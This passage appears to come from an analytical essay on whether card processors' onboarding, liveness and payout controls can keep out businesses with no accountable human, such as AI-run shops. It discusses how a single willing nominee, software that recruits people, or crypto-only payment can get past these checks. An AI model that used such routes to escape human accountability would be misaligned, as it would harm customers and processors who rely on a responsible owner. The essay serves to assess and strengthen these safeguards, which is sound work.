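| Website reviews and test purchases | None | None | None | None | Continuing |

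Most of the checks that give information about a person happen only once. Nearly all the continuing checks measure money and sales, and they would give the same results for Ana's shop and the nominee's. A payout delay or reserve makes somebody wait for money, but the processor can't tell from it whether that is the person named on the form.

A phone call is a weaker check than it was a few years ago, because a voice that can discuss the business no longer shows that a person is on the line. Customers at Andon Market buy things by picking up a receiver and talking to Luna, an AI, and the Stockholm café's AI manager interviewed job applicants by phone. Calling a number that the processor found independently can still expose a stolen identity.

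No check in the table gives strong evidence that a person will respond. Stripe can confirm that Ana was in front of a camera on the day she applied, but if she died the following week, the shop could keep answering Stripe's requests for documents until one required her to appear on camera again.

### Is onboarding the main barrier?

Onboarding checks look weak in the prosecuted cases. CardReady's signers, the Sacramento identities and Legion Media's straw owners all passed them, and when processors closed accounts, it was usually because of what happened after onboarding. On this evidence, payout control, reserves and monitoring are the main checks that stop these businesses.

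But those cases are a biased sample, because a company that gives up when the form asks for a name commits no fraud and never appears in court. Processors don't seem to publish how many applicants abandon the form there, and such a figure would mostly count honest people who couldn't find a tax number. Court records therefore can't show whether onboarding stops many businesses with no accountable human or hardly any.

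The checks have two separate aims. The first is to limit the losses a bad shop can cause, and the later controls are clearly better at this. Onboarding checks on a nominee would save no money if the poster shop stopped delivering, but a 14-day payout delay would leave its processor with about $9,300 to put towards refunds, whether or not the owner's name was genuine.

The other aim is to keep out a business that has no accountable human, even if it behaves well. The later controls barely help with this. The harmless poster shop has about six disputes in three months, worth $300, which is far below the minimums for the networks' monitoring programs or for a MATCH listing over chargebacks, so it could trade for years. The only check that might stop it is the requirement to name and verify a person.

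Onboarding is the main barrier to a business with no accountable human, but it is a low one because a single willing signer is enough to pass it. A reviewer also can't assume that the signer works for a human, since software can already recruit people. The software that manages Andon Labs' café wrote job advertisements, screened CVs and made offers by itself. Nominees would be harder to use if processors checked whether they had real authority and something to lose, but processors rarely ask small merchants for evidence of either.

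It may not matter if the harmless shop stays open, since its customers get their posters and its processor gets its fees. It would be a problem if the shop changed what it sold, which could be hard to detect. Eaze's customers were satisfied too, and the payments alone revealed little. A processor can close such an account, but nobody would face any personal consequence, and the same software could presumably start again under another name.

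The best improvement would be to combine the two kinds of control. A processor could require the named owner to repeat the face and liveness check every year and whenever the payout account changed, and hold payouts until the owner completed it. Stripe already pauses payouts when verification is missing. A yearly check would catch an owner who had died or a nominee who had stopped cooperating, but not a nominee who was still being paid to take the check.

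The number of honest owners whose payouts a yearly check would freeze depends on the liveness system. For a processor with 10,000 merchants, the error rates described earlier suggest it could be fewer than 50 a year with Paravision's system, or about 600 with the active system that rejected 6% of real people. With Paravision's system, a yearly check seems worthwhile, at least for merchants whose owner the processor hasn't dealt with since signup.

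These checks apply only to businesses that want to take cards. An AI system can also receive digital currency. The Miami Herald, citing DailyCoin, reports that x402, a protocol for payments by software, had handled more than $600 million through nearly 500,000 active wallets by early 2026. A shop paid only in digital currency doesn't need a merchant account, so it would never apply to a processor, and its customers would have no card issuer to complain to.
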